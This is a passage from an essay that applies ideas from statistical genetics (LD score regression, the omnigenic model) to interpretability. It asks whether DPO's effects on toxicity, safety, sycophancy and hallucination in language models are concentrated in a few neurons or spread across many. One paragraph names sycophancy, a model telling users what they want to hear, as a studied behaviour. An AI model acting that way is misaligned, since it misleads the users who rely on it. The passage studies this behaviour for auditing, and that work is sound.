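E[χ²ⱼ] = N·(τ₁·l(j, 1) + τ₂·l(j, 2) + …) + N·a + 1

where N is the number of people and a again allows for confounding. If the categories don't overlap, τ is the heritability per SNP in each one. If they do, a SNP's heritability is the sum of the τ values of all the categories it belongs to. A computer estimates the τ values by regressing χ² on the split LD scores, and needs only published GWAS results plus a reference sample with similar ancestry.

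Finucane and colleagues found that regions of DNA that have changed little across mammals contained 2.6% of SNPs but accounted for 35% of the heritability, averaged over nine traits. That is an enrichment of about 13 (35/2.6).

To see how a regression can detect this, suppose a study has 100,000 people, a million SNPs, a heritability of 0.5 and no confounding. The 26,000 SNPs in conserved regions each contribute about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ to the heritability, and the others about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ each. A SNP with an LD score of 100, all from SNPs outside the conserved regions, has an expected χ² of 4.3. If 10 of those 100 units came from conserved SNPs instead, the expected χ² would be 10.7. This holds even if the SNP being tested is outside the conserved regions and has no effect of its own.

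To estimate standard errors, Finucane and colleagues divided the genome into 200 blocks of neighbouring SNPs, left out one block at a time and measured how much the estimates changed. Leaving out single SNPs would have made the standard errors much too small, because neighbouring SNPs carry nearly the same information.

The enrichment estimate also depends on which other categories are in the model. In one simulation, all the variants that affected the trait lay just outside regions of open chromatin, where DNA is packed loosely enough for proteins to reach it. The true enrichment of the open regions was therefore 0. A model with only two categories, open and everything else, greatly overestimated it because effects from neighboring DNA counted toward the open regions. A model with 53 overlapping categories, including buffer zones around each type of region, came much closer. The researchers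 still couldn't rule out bias from categories missing from the model.

### Immune cells and fetal brain

A person's cells all have essentially the same DNA, but different cells use different parts of it. Chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around show which parts are active. Finucane and colleagues added 220 maps of these marks, from many cell types, to the 53-category model one at a time. They tested whether each map's τ was above zero, which would mean that the marked regions contributed more heritability than their general features would predict. The table lists the top-ranked cell type for six of their 17 traits.

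| Trait | Top cell type | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease | Th17 immune cells | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Th17 immune cells | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Schizophrenia | Fetal brain | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Bipolar disorder | Mid frontal lobe | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LDL cholesterol | Liver | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fasting glucose | Pancreatic islets | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

With 3,740 tests, the strict threshold was about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and Crohn's disease, rheumatoid arthritis and schizophrenia all had associations with p-values well below it. Under a looser threshold that allows about 5% false discoveries, 40 cell types were associated with Crohn's disease, of which 39 were immune cells and one was the lining of the colon. One set of enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes, contained 0.4% of SNPs but accounted for about 15% of the heritability of Crohn's disease and two other immune diseases, an enrichment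 of nearly 40-fold. The same enhancers had no detectable enrichment in the non-immune traits.

The method found enrichment in the liver for cholesterol and in pancreatic islets for glucose. Any doctor would have guessed these results, which is a good reason to trust the less obvious ones. The method also found enrichment in the central nervous system for smoking, which a researcher could hardly have inferred from the one significant location in the smoking GWAS.

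The p-values measure the strength of the evidence, which depends partly on the size of each GWAS, so they don't show that fetal brain matters more in schizophrenia than Th17 cells do in Crohn's disease. The top cell type may also rank first only because it resembles the one involved. When Finucane and colleagues simulated a trait that acted through fetal brain, fetal brain ranked first 78% of the time, and a closely correlated cell type ranked first in another 20% of cases. The method can't rank a cell type that has no map.

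### The omnigenic model

These results seem to support the familiar view that a disease comes from many small faults in a few relevant pathways. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, applied the same method to the same diseases and thought the enrichment was surprisingly weak.

DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or no heritability, as expected. But regions active in nearly every tissue contributed about as much heritability per SNP as regions active only in the relevant one, with rheumatoid arthritis the one clear exception. In schizophrenia, genes active specifically in the brain had the most heritability per SNP, yet broadly active genes contributed more in total because there are so many of them. When Boyle and colleagues sorted genes by function, a category's share of heritability mostly followed its size. For Crohn's disease,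 rheumatoid arthritis and schizophrenia, the largest category contributed the most. It consists of genes whose proteins bind to other proteins, a description too broad to indicate much about a gene's role. Boyle and colleagues also cited an estimate that at least 71% of million-letter stretches of the genome contribute to schizophrenia.

Boyle and colleagues explained this with the omnigenic model, which assumes that a modest number of core genes affect the disease directly. The genes active in a cell regulate one another through a dense network, so almost any of them is only a few steps from a core gene. A variant that slightly changes one of the other genes, called peripheral genes, will slightly change the core genes too. Each effect is tiny, but they suggest that peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. At 100 to 1, if each peripheral gene contributed a twentieth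 as much variance as a core gene, peripheral genes would account for five sixths of the total.

Boyle and colleagues also offered a possible formal definition of the distinction between core and peripheral genes. If we know the DNA sequence and activity of every core gene, the same information about peripheral genes should add nothing to what we know about the disease. The distinction is therefore testable in principle, but testing it requires measuring gene activity in the right cells at the right time.

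Boyle and colleagues' best evidence that core genes exist came from rare mutations. Studies of rare variants in schizophrenia had repeatedly found enrichment in genes for synapses, the junctions between neurons, in one case with a p-value of 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹. The 108 locations from the GWAS included some of these genes, but no functional category was significantly enriched overall. Natural selection keeps mutations that badly damage important genes rare, so these mutations add little to heritability even if researchers can learn a lot about the disease from them. Boyle and colleagues therefore recommended sequencing the protein-coding part of the genome to find such mutations.

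### Are core genes worth looking for?

Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018), in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, accepted most of the data but objected to the assumption that core genes are few. If biology has many backup systems, a disease might have very many core genes, which in practice would be hard to distinguish from having none.

They also thought weak enrichment was to be expected, because catalogues of gene function are poor. The usual lists of synaptic genes, for instance, bore little resemblance to what was known about synapses. Bad labels can dilute a strong signal. If 5% of genes truly accounted for 30% of heritability, their enrichment would be 6. But if only half the genes on the list belonged there and the rest were ordinary genes, the measured enrichment would drop to about 3.4. So enrichment ratios alone can't show whether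 a disease is diffuse, as the figures suggested to Boyle and colleagues, or more concentrated but measured with a bad catalogue.

In practice, the disagreement was about how to spend research money, and Wray and colleagues wanted larger GWAS first. They cited a sequencing study of 4,877 schizophrenia patients that had found no single gene with an excess of rare variants. They also calculated that, for a disease affecting 1% of people, detecting a variant that is on 0.1% of chromosomes and multiplies the odds of disease by 2.9 takes as many people as detecting one that is on 50% of chromosomes and multiplies the odds by 1.1. They added that a gene can be medically important even if its known effect is small, since many approved drugs act on genes that GWAS had linked to disease only through common variants with weak effects.

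In 2022 the SCHEMA consortium, with about 24,000 patients, linked rare damaging variants in ten genes to schizophrenia. This supported both Boyle and colleagues' claim that sequencing could find such genes and Wray and colleagues' claim that it needed larger samples. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, from Pritchard's group, reports that even a simpler trait, the level of urate in the blood, can be hugely polygenic. That makes it harder to argue that diseases are polygenic because they are mixtures of several processes.

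Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, formalised the omnigenic model around the effects that genes have on distant genes. *Trans-eQTLs reveal the architecture of human gene regulatory networks* (2026) used 43,301 blood samples and found such effects for 56.2% of genes. This makes the proposed route plausible, but it doesn't show that the effects converge on a small number of core genes. According to Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025), in *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, the core genes and the paths leading to them are still unknown for most traits.

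### Switching genes off

Geneticists can't experiment on people's genomes, so they experiment on cells. In a method called Perturb-seq, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene in each of many cells, then measure the activity of all the other genes in every cell. This gives them a map of which genes influence which.

In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) combined such a map with human genetic data. The only published genome-wide map at the time came from a leukaemia cell line, so they first ran stratified LD score regression on 468 traits to find which ones could be studied in those cells. Only traits of red blood cells and their precursors were enriched. They focused on the average amount of haemoglobin in a red blood cell.

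The human data came from people who carry a mutation that disables one copy of a gene. Such mutations are rare, but they show the direction of a gene's effect, which a χ² statistic does not. If turning a gene down in the dish lowers the activity of a haemoglobin gene, people with a disabled copy of the first gene should have less haemoglobin per cell. Across 9,498 genes, the effects in the dish and in people were correlated (p = 3 × 10⁻⁷). Of the ten genes with the largest effects in people, seven had a detectable effect on the haemoglobin gene in the dish, all in the predicted direction.

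They then grouped genes into 60 programs, sets of genes that become more or less active together, and built a diagram of how genes affect haemoglobin through these programs. The diagram included haemoglobin production, the cell cycle and autophagy, the process by which cells digest their own parts. It predicted the correct direction of effect for 43 of 59 top genes, significantly better than chance. It also suggested that the gene *SUPT5H* has one of the largest effects because it acts through all three processes in the same direction.

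Some findings should worry anyone who relies on gene sets. Genes that regulate autophagy were strongly associated with haemoglobin, but the genes in the autophagy program had no significant average effect. Someone who averaged the effects of "autophagy genes" might have concluded that autophagy didn't matter. In the program for the phase of the cell cycle when DNA is copied, the genes and their regulators had effects in opposite directions. GWAS hits were also only modestly enriched among the top 200 regulators of the haemoglobin gene, with an odds ratio of 2.1, compared with 6.3 for hits from the disabling mutations.

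Other groups have applied the approach to immune disease. In *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues (2026) switched off 1,032 regulatory regions in human T cells, most of them containing variants linked to immune diseases. One region associated with Crohn's disease lies inside the gene *PDE4A*, but switching it off did not affect *PDE4A*. Instead, it reduced the activity of *TYK2*, 56,000 DNA letters away, by a few per cent. Turning *TYK2* down directly changed the activity of a well-known group of genes involved in inflammation. Together, these results trace the full path from a variant to a mechanism, which an enrichment ratio cannot do. *TYK2* is already the target of an approved psoriasis drug.

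Moonen and colleagues also traced the effects outwards from 89 genes controlled by disease-linked regions, and within two steps the effects reached 56% of all the genes tested. The omnigenic model predicts this kind of connectedness, although turning a gene down in the lab disturbs it much more than most natural variants do. The connectedness also limits what enrichment can reveal, because a category containing 56% of genes can't have an enrichment above 1.8 even if it accounts for everything.

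The maps are growing quickly. In a study published in August 2026, Ronghui Zhu, Emma Dann and colleagues, working with Pritchard and the immunologist Alex Marson, switched off nearly 12,800 genes one by one in T cells from blood donors. According to Gladstone Institutes, the resulting map covers 22 million cells and shows that the same genes form different circuits in resting cells and in cells fighting an infection.

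### What an enrichment result requires

The categories must be chosen without using the trait data. Finucane and colleagues' maps of active DNA came from laboratory measurements of cells, made without reference to who had Crohn's disease. Choosing a category after seeing the effects can create apparent enrichment where none exists. If a million weight changes are random noise, the largest 1% still contain about 8% of the total squared change, an apparent enrichment of 8. An auditor who picks the neurons that changed most and then reports that the change is concentrated in them makes the same mistake. The auditor could avoid it by choosing neurons based on how they respond to toxic prompts in the base model, before looking at the weight difference.

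The comparison weights also have to match the layer's size and correlation structure. Weights in the same LoRA adapter change together, much as neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, so comparing a layer with randomly scattered weights would exaggerate the evidence. Whole neurons or blocks of similar size from elsewhere in the network would make a fairer comparison. Reference fine-tunes could then serve as the equivalent of the other genes in a competitive test. If a model's weight changes cluster in its middle layers after refusal training, but just as much after training on cooking recipes, the clustering isn't specific to refusal. Nobody seems to have applied stratified LD score regression or this kind of competitive test to a weight difference.

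## Toxicity in four language models: a change spread over all neurons

Experiments on toxicity (insults, slurs and other abusive text) provide some of the clearest evidence that alignment fine-tuning can work through many small changes. Toxicity is convenient to study because a classifier can score a model's output between 0 and 1. Two research groups used the same method to train models to be less toxic, then compared them before and after. One group attributed the improvement to a few neurons becoming less active, while the other found that those neurons accounted for only a small part of it.

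### Training on pairs of answers

Both groups used direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of preference training that doesn't need a separate grader. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For any answer y, define

r(y) = log(probability of y under the model in training / probability of y under the original model)

The loss for one example is then

loss = −log σ(β · (r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

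where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant such as 0.1. At the start both values of r are 0, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes each word of a 64-word rejected answer 15% less likely and leaves the preferred answer alone. Then r(rejected) is 64 × log 0.85, or about −10.4, and the loss falls to 0.30. No single word had to become much less likely.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, and this may also favour small, widespread changes. As a rough illustration, suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared weight changes. Moving one weight by 1 then gives a penalty of 1, while moving 10,000 equally useful weights by 0.0001 each has the same total effect and a penalty of only 0.0001. The real penalty applies to predictions and not directly to weights, but Lee, Bai and colleagues also suspected, in *A Mechanistic Understanding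 of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), that it was why the changes they found were so small and spread out.

### The toxic neurons of GPT-2

Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters. In a model of this type, each word has a running list of activations called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of thousands of neurons. If x is the residual stream when it reaches the MLP, neuron i has the activation

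mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

and the MLP adds m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … to the stream. The key vector kᵢ determines what the neuron responds to, and the value vector vᵢ determines what it adds. Both consist of weights. Researchers can check which words a value vector makes more likely, and some of GPT-2's value vectors promote swear words.

To find such vectors systematically, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, they averaged the final-layer residual stream over all its words. The probe learned weights w such that σ(w · x) estimates the probability that a comment with average x is toxic. Since w is also a direction in the space of activations, they could select the 128 value vectors that pointed most nearly the same way, the toxic vectors.

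DPO then reduced GPT-2's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen because they tend to draw out toxic text. The parameters barely changed, and each part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means exactly the same direction). The toxic value vectors remained, but their neurons were less active. Lee and colleagues traced this to a small shift in the residual stream, to which many value vectors in earlier layers contributed.

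Their explanation therefore already had a polygenic part. It resembles the omnigenic model of disease, with many peripheral changes acting through a few core neurons. To support it, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10, and toxicity rose back to 0.458. The neurons can therefore still produce toxic text when amplified, but this doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active.

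### Patching four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that directly (a different Yang from the height study). They used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. They ran the original model with the activations of selected neurons set to their average values after DPO, and scored the toxicity of its output. If toxicity fell as far as it had under DPO, the changes in those neurons would be enough to explain the effect.

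They repeated this in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, with the same 1,199 prompts but a different toxicity classifier. In each model, they selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned most closely with a toxicity probe.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
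| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect recovered | 24% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

(Another table in the paper gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise its share to about 18%.) The toxic neurons account for the largest share of the effect in GPT-2, the only model that Lee and colleagues had studied, but even there they account for only a quarter of it.

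This looks a lot like the early GWAS of height, in which about 50 significant SNPs explained 5% of the variance. The top neurons are still unusually important for their number. In Llama, 256 of the 458,752 MLP neurons are 0.056% of the total but recover 3.1% of the effect, which is about a 56-fold enrichment. In Mistral, the enrichment is almost 300-fold. Yang and colleagues selected the neurons without looking at what DPO had changed, so a fair enrichment test mainly still needs a comparison with random sets of 256 neurons from the same layers.

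The obvious candidates account for little in both cases, but the two percentages measure different things. One is the share of variance among people that a GWAS hit explains, and the other is the share of one model's change that the patched neurons recover.

### Half the neurons push the other way

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated a contribution for every neuron:

cᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · w/|w|

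A positive cᵢ means that the neuron adds less in the toxic direction after DPO. The value was positive for 58% of neurons in GPT-2, 53% in Llama, and 52% in both Gemma and Mistral, while the remaining neurons added more. Measured this way, DPO's effect is the fairly small difference between a large total decrease and a large total increase.

The researchers then sorted the toxicity-reducing neurons into four groups by whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was originally positive or negative. Activations in these models can be slightly negative, so a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity can still add to it. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2, 0.278 in Llama, 0.260 in Gemma and 0.138 in Mistral. These reductions are 121%, 85%, 94% and 117% of the reduction from DPO.

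These figures are less impressive than they look, because the four groups cover every combination of signs and so together contain all the neurons with a positive cᵢ. If the contributions of 100,000 neurons were pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about half would be positive, with an average of 0.8, and they would add up to a reduction of about 40,000. The negative half would cancel nearly all of it, leaving a total typically within a few hundred of zero. Patching only the positive half would then appear to remove a great deal of toxicity, even though the training had achieved nothing. Selecting on the result also causes the winner's curse, which exaggerates real effects, but here the whole effect could be an artefact.

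Yang and colleagues suggest that the patch beats DPO because it leaves out the opposing neurons. When they patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in all four models. The probe therefore helps predict which changes reduce toxicity, but the four-group result can't show that DPO worked by coordinating these neurons. A useful control would shuffle the activation changes among neurons, select the half that now reduce the projection onto the probe, and patch those. If toxicity fell about as much, we would learn very little about DPO from the original result.

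A result from Yang and colleagues gives some reason to worry about the outcome. They compared each neuron's change in activation with its alignment to the toxicity probe and found correlations between 0.001 and 0.004. Only Mistral's was significant at the 5% level, and barely. They concluded that the changes were largely random. A very slight bias across hundreds of thousands of neurons could still add up, but these correlations are too small to distinguish such a bias from none.

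Their best evidence for the power of small changes comes from an experiment that avoids the selection problem. They chose 55% of the neurons using only the original model, and changed each activation by 1% in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same score as after DPO, and GPT-2's fell to 0.203. Text quality fell more than it did under DPO. In Llama, a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. Many small, coordinated changes can therefore reduce toxicity, although DPO may not have reduced it that way.

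### The effects don't simply add up

The published toxicity scores allow a rough check of additivity. In Llama, the four groups are nearly equal in size and contribute about equally to the change along the probe. If their effects on toxicity were additive, each should lower the score by about 0.055. When Yang and colleagues patched one group after another, the score fell by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113 in turn.

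One possible reason is that the models always produced the most likely next word. Making a swear word slightly less likely doesn't change the output until another word becomes more likely, and then the rest of the sentence may change too. The group patched last would seem the most important because the earlier groups had already brought the model close to switching to another word.

The opposing neurons provide a second check. In GPT-2, patching the toxicity-reducing neurons lowered the score by 0.406, and patching the opposing ones raised it by 0.308. Together these give a net reduction of 0.098, but DPO lowered the score by 0.335. The mismatch is proportionally larger in Gemma, where the net reduction is 0.030 and DPO's was 0.243. The two figures are closer in Llama and Mistral, but DPO's is still larger in both.

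Some of this may have causes other than interactions between neurons. DPO also changed the attention parts of the network, which move information between words, but the patches did not change them. Patching the opposing neurons in GPT-2 badly damaged its general language ability, so its toxicity score of 0.853 may partly reflect broken text. Patching both sets of neurons at once would help separate these explanations.

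Other work suggests that neurons can compensate for one another. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) searches for neurons behind refusals in models that process both images and text. The procedure resembles a GWAS with an experiment added. A probe narrows about a million neurons to about a thousand, and the researchers then patch each one, compare it with 300 control neurons and correct for multiple testing. They repeat the search to find backup neurons that compensate when others stop working. If a neuron has a good backup, patching it alone could show almost no effect even though the behaviour normally depends on it.

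### From activations back to weights

The effect may be spread over all the neurons even if the weight changes that cause it are not, because an activation depends on everything earlier in the network. If fine-tuning changed a single value vector in an early layer, the residual stream would shift, and so could the activations of thousands of later neurons. Yang and colleagues measured activations, which in genetic terms are closer to gene activity than to DNA. To find out how widely the weight changes behind DPO's effect are spread, an auditor would have to reset groups of weights and see how the behaviour changes.

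The probe comes from the final layer, and the formula for cᵢ counts only what a neuron adds directly in that layer's toxic direction. It therefore misses any effect an early neuron has through later ones, which may be most of that neuron's effect. Yang and colleagues found that the reduction generally grew towards the later layers, and acknowledged that using a final-layer probe might partly explain this.

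Toxicity may also be several traits. In GPT-2, the researchers extracted three directions from the toxic value vectors, corresponding roughly to obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of all value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another, so the four groups no longer applied. Three coin flips would also give a mix of heads and tails 75% of the time, which suggests that a neuron's role in one kind of toxicity is almost unrelated to its role in the others.

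The training data may have made the single probe look better than it is. Lee and colleagues produced the toxic answers for training by pushing GPT-2's activations in the probe's toxic direction, and Yang and colleagues used pairs made the same way. Training therefore taught the models to avoid much the same kind of toxicity that the probe detects. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), DPO against one probe cut the rate of toxic output from 23% to about 15%, but other probes could still detect toxicity well in the model's activations. A newly trained probe scored 0.926, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

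Like a rank-1 adapter, DPO may change many numbers along a single direction. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO's effect by adding one fixed direction to the model's final hidden state, but notes that this approximation can't capture behaviour that depends on context.

### Later tests and other behaviours

No one seems to have repeated the four-group analysis, but Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, studied the same kind of training in GPT-2 and Gemma models. DPO's changes were again small and diffuse, but activations changed most in the neurons most aligned with the toxic direction or most opposed to it, and little in neutral ones. The near-zero correlations could still hold if the strongly aligned neurons change a lot but in both directions, because the increases and decreases would cancel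 out.

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about safety in general. They trained three models with DPO to avoid harmful answers and ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed. Patching the top 20,000, or 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety gain. Patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. This test is fairer than the four-group one because they ranked neurons by the size of the change, whether it helped or hurt.

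This result still doesn't show that 5% of the changes produced 90% of the effect, because Chen and colleagues copied activations from the trained model, and those activations already included the effects of all upstream changes. Most of the top neurons they list for Llama 2 are in layers 26 to 30 of 32, after much of the network's computation has happened. Their training method also only rescaled each neuron's activation, so the results may not apply to full fine-tuning. Moreover, 20,000 neurons is a large number, and many of the top ones promote tokens unrelated to safety, such as food words or closing brackets, much as peripheral genes have no obvious connection to a disease.

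The safety neurons also overlapped heavily with those that changed most in training for helpfulness. When the researchers copied the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from a helpful model into a safe one, the safe model became more helpful and less safe. An auditor who found a change concentrated in these neurons would not know whether it was for safety or helpfulness.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, looks moderately concentrated. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) selected about 3% of the neurons in two models and retrained only those. These neurons carried 20% of the total weight in a sycophancy probe, an enrichment of about 6 or 7, but the other 80% of the weight lay in other neurons.

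The strongest claim that a behavior is concentrated in a few neurons concerns hallucination, when a model makes up facts. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of neurons were enough to predict it. In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 neurons were enough to classify answers to trivia questions as true or false with 77% accuracy. But accuracy was 62% with the same number of randomly chosen neurons, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the signal is available almost anywhere in the network.

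Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-tested the claim in the same model and found a problem much like linkage disequilibrium. Of 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. The method uses a penalty that favours short lists, so it tends to pick one neuron from a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. Silencing nine selected neurons lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, although silencing neurons that promote hallucination should raise it. Silencing random neurons lowered the share to 48.2%.

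The lists also generalize poorly from one subject to another. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested such classifiers on six subjects, including law, finance and science, in five models. The average score was 0.783 when a classifier was tested on the subject it was trained on, but only 0.563 on a different subject, where guessing would score 0.5. The height scores similarly lost most of their accuracy in populations of different ancestry.

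Gao and colleagues also found that, in most models, instruction tuning had changed the weights of their hallucination neurons less than those of the average neuron. As with GPT-2's toxic vectors, the neurons most obviously connected to the behaviour were largely inherited from the base model, so an auditor who ranked neurons by the size of their weight change would probably miss them.

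## Deleting and rounding weight differences: do the small effects add up?

An auditor could estimate the effect of each weight change and add the effects up, as a polygenic score does, instead of ranking weights by how far they moved. This works only if the effects are roughly additive. The effects of patching toxic neurons did not add up very well, but those experiments changed activations rather than weights. Much of the evidence about weights comes from engineers who wanted more efficient ways to store and combine fine-tuned models.

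### An effect for every weight

The formula for first-order effects, with slopes gᵢ and weight changes Δᵢ, is the start of a longer series. If S is the behaviour score, Taylor's theorem gives

S(fine-tuned) = S(base) + Σ gᵢΔᵢ + ½ ΣΣ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ + …

The first sum contains the first-order effects and is additive. In the double sum, Hᵢⱼ is how much the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Terms with two different weights are interactions, and terms with i = j are the curvature of a single weight's effect. Halving every weight change halves the first sum but quarters the second, so the first sum dominates if the changes are small enough.

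Developers already compute gradients in training, and one forward and one backward pass per prompt give the slope for every weight. Multiplying each slope by the weight's change gives billions of effects without an association study. There is also no linkage disequilibrium to correct for, because each slope describes a change in one weight with the others held fixed. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses the same expansion to score training examples for safety risk.

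The score has to vary smoothly. Toxicity measured on a model's most likely words, as in the patching experiments, changes in jumps, so the auditor could use the log-probability of a toxic continuation instead.

Interactions are a more serious problem. In the earlier example, one layer learns to detect dangerous requests and another learns to refuse when it receives the signal. A minimal version is the score S = u × v, where fine-tuning moves both u and v from 0 to 1. In the base model, the slope for u is v, which is 0, and the slope for v is also 0, so both first-order effects are zero although the score rises from 0 to 1. Using the slopes in the fine-tuned model gives an effect of 1 for each weight and a total of 2, twice the real change.

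Integrated gradients correct the total by averaging each slope along the straight path between the two models. Here they give 0.5 for each weight and 1 altogether, and the total is exact for any smooth score. They require a handful of gradient calculations instead of one. But the even split between u and v comes from the choice of path, so Lewontin's objection still applies.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) describes the same difficulty with neurons. If a task is new to a model, the neurons that look important before fine-tuning can differ drastically from those that perform the task after it. Chen, Zhu and Wang estimate importance after fine-tuning by averaging sensitivities at the start and at a projected end point. An auditor has an easier job, because the fine-tuned model already exists.

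### How far the approximation holds

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, tested the first-order approximation on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. For each of 100 factual prompts, they computed the gradient of the correct answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) with respect to the weights in layer 10. They then moved those weights a set distance along the gradient and compared the actual change in the logit with the predicted change.

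| Length of the update | Actual change per unit of predicted change | R² across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The prediction is excellent up to a length of 0.001, still good at 0.01 and almost useless at 0.1. Real fine-tuning usually moves the weights much further. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 maths examples, which moved the average weight by 0.00049. In a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that makes the update at least 2 units long, 20 times the length at which the approximation failed in Qwen. The lengths aren't directly comparable, because Chang and colleagues moved in the direction that changes one logit fastest, and most of a real fine-tune's movement probably has little effect on any particular logit. Still,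 an auditor can't assume that a real weight difference is small enough for the approximation to hold.

The same paper reports that in Qwen3-4B, the gradient for completing "The capital of France is" with the right answer was very similar to the gradient for completing "The capital of France is not" with the same word. Across many such pairs, the gradients in the last layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.85. The weight changes with the largest effects on the affirmative prompt would therefore look much like those for its negation, and many may just make a word more likely in general. An auditor interested in what the model believes would do better to score the difference between the word's log-probabilities after the two prompts.

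Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied whole fine-tuning runs. They trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, and compared each result with a linearized model that keeps only the first-order terms. They penalised movement away from the base weights with strength λ, and proved a bound on the gap between the two models that depends on λ.

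On film-review sentences, the two models' predictions differed by a KL divergence of 0.54 without the penalty. For a single sentence, that is roughly the difference between a prediction made with 96% confidence and one made with 50%. With the strongest penalty, the divergence fell to 0.32 and accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. On a grammar task, the same penalty reduced the divergence from 0.21 to 0.11. Weaker penalties did not reliably reduce the divergence, and several slightly increased it on the film reviews. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning is not always in the linear regime, so their paper's title is rather stronger than its evidence. They also trained the linearized model separately, so part of the divergence may come from the two models learning different weights. An auditor would instead put the real weight difference into the first-order formula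 and compare the result with the real change in behaviour.

More encouragingly, *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) reports average errors of 0.4% to 2.4% for first-order approximations in four settings, ranging from image classification to robot control. But when a model's output changes only slightly, an error of 1% in the output can be a large part of that change.

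Their main subject is how training tasks combine. They predicted a model's performance from the list of tasks in its training set, first assuming that task effects add and then allowing interactions. In image classification and modular arithmetic, the additive predictions had errors three to four times as large. Effects can therefore be nearly additive across small weight changes and still interact strongly across training data. Clarke and colleagues' diluted transcripts, which did more harm when mixed with clean ones, are probably an example of such an interaction.

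### Deleting most of the weight difference

If a behaviour depends on the sum of very many small effects, a random sample of them should be enough to estimate the total. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, tried something very similar with a method called DARE ("drop and rescale"). DARE sets each entry of the weight difference to zero with probability p, which returns that weight to its base value, and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, about a tenth of the changes remain, and each becomes ten times as large.

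They applied this to models fine-tuned to follow instructions, solve maths problems or write code. Deleting 90% of the weight difference hardly affected most test scores. A maths model with 70 billion parameters still did well with 99% deleted, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters did not.

With p = 0.99, these edits make the weight difference about ten times as long and leave it with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to the original. Anyone comparing the two lists of numbers would think they came from unrelated fine-tunes.

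Without rescaling, deleting just 30% or 40% of the weight difference noticeably lowered scores. With 90% deleted, the internal representations of a 7-billion-parameter maths model had a cosine similarity to the original ones above 0.95 with rescaling, but about 0.68 without it. This counts against the idea that deletion works simply because the weight difference contains spare copies of everything. If it did, losing some copies should do little harm even without rescaling. If the effects instead add up, removing 40% of them at random removes about 40% of the total.

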